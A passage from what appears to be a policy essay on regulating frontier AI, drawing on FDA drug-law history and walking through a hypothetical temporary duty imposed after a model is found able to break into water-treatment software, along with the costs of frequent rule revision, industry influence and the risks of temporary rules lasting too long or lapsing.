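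Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out requiring approval for AI. The FDA itself started without a general veto over medicines, since a 1906 law let the government inspect and remove drugs only after they went on sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and the requirement to prove that a drug works came in 1962. Lighter AI rules could similarly teach regulators how to define a model and compare tests. But American drug law advanced partly through crises, and Carpenter and Ezell warn that the worst AI risks may create conditions "from which it is hard to escape". For a risk such as help with biological weapons, a government could require approval now for a narrow set of capabilities and keep learning about the rest.

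### A temporary duty, step by step

Suppose a statute lets a country's AI regulator demand test results and impose duties that last up to six months. In March 2028, a public testing institute finds that a new model can break into a copy of the software that runs water treatment plants.

| Date | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | The model succeeds in 6 of 20 attempts | Testing institute |
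| 10 March | Large developers must send in their own results within a week | Regulator |
| 20 March | The regulator publishes a draft duty, with seven days for comments | Regulator |
| 3 April | The duty takes effect | Regulator |
| By 13 May | The duty ends unless legislators approve it | Legislature |
| 1 September | An evaluation appears, with the data behind it | Independent panel |
| 3 October | The duty expires unless the regulator has confirmed or changed it | Regulator |

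The duty requires developers to check the identity of customers who use their models for security work on industrial systems, and to report suspicious requests monthly. When the regulator adopts the duty, it also publishes what evidence it will collect and which findings would lead it to change the duty.

If new models can still break in by September, and the checks catch real attackers while turning away few water engineers, the regulator would confirm the duty as an ordinary rule, reviewed every two years. If attackers get around the checks by spreading their work over many accounts, it could replace identity checks with monitoring across accounts. If the software's makers have fixed the flaws and no model succeeds in 60 new attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 5%. Letting the duty lapse would be justified only if that rate were tolerable, so the panel might ask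 for more tests first.

The duty takes effect 28 days after the discovery. SB 53 was introduced on 7 January 2025 and took effect almost a year later, on 1 January 2026, not counting the failed attempt in 2024. At METR's current doubling time, AI time horizons would grow by about a fifth in 28 days and almost tenfold in a year.

This comparison favors the combined design because it assumes that the broad statute already exists. If passing that statute took three years, a rule for a risk that appeared today would take much longer than under a narrow law. A government without such a statute could first pass a narrow law that includes a rulemaking power, as New York did. The 28 days also exclude the time before anyone ran the test. The duty couldn't bind someone who had already downloaded an open-weight model with the same capability.

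Gathering evidence after a product is on sale is also hard. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. The regulator had less leverage once the drugs were on sale. Frontier developers release new models often, so a regulator with the necessary power could require them to provide any evidence still owed on the last model before releasing the next.

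### What frequent revision costs

A company that spends months training a model needs to know which rules will apply when it finishes. In its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), LawAI accepts that numerical thresholds will need updating but warns that large or unpredictable changes make long-term planning difficult. It recommends predictable periodic reviews and fixed procedures for updates. For California's review, the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists criteria for a new definition, including whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it and whether outsiders can verify this. A regulator could also limit ordinary changes to two set dates a year and reserve emergency duties for dangers that can't wait.

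Frequent revision also gives companies more chances to influence the rules. They know more about their models than officials do, and the largest can afford to comment on every draft. Regulators can limit this influence by publishing companies' comments and meetings, having independent testers repeat important results, and paying outside experts to review technical drafts. An agency's funding can also give companies influence. The FDA has relied partly on company fees since 1992, and it negotiates performance goals with the industry every five years. New York instead charges each large developer a share of the office's costs, which leaves less to bargain over. But keeping the details in a statute wouldn't remove industry influence. The legislature cut audits and the power to update definitions from SB 53 before any agency was involved.

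Voters have less control over rules that officials can change in weeks. LawAI notes the fear that an agency with broad discretion could extend its powers far beyond what legislators intended. A statute can limit those powers, for instance by letting the agency impose temporary duties to test, report and restrict access, but leaving a permanent ban on a type of model to legislators. In Britain, ministers can sometimes put an urgent rule into effect immediately, but it lapses unless both houses of Parliament approve it within a few weeks. The worked example uses the same approach. Congress can't simply copy the EU's veto over delegated acts, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can cancel an agency's decision only if both houses agree and the president has a chance to veto.

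Temporary rules can also last longer than the reasons for them. In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily banned a class of fentanyl-related substances. Congress extended the ban repeatedly before making it permanent in July 2025. Keeping the ban may well have been right, but scientists complained for years that it restricted research on untested substances. A statute could forbid a second renewal unless an independent evaluator had published its findings and legislators had voted on them.

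The opposite failure is a rule that ends because nobody acts. American rules requiring high-risk chemical plants to guard against terrorists lapsed in July 2023 when the Senate didn't vote to renew them, although nobody had shown that the plants were safe. The statute could give a duty that guards against irreversible harm one short automatic extension if its evaluation is late, and let a duty on a milder risk lapse. Regulators should also spread out the expiry dates, because a small office with ten temporary rules ending in the same month would struggle to evaluate any of them properly.
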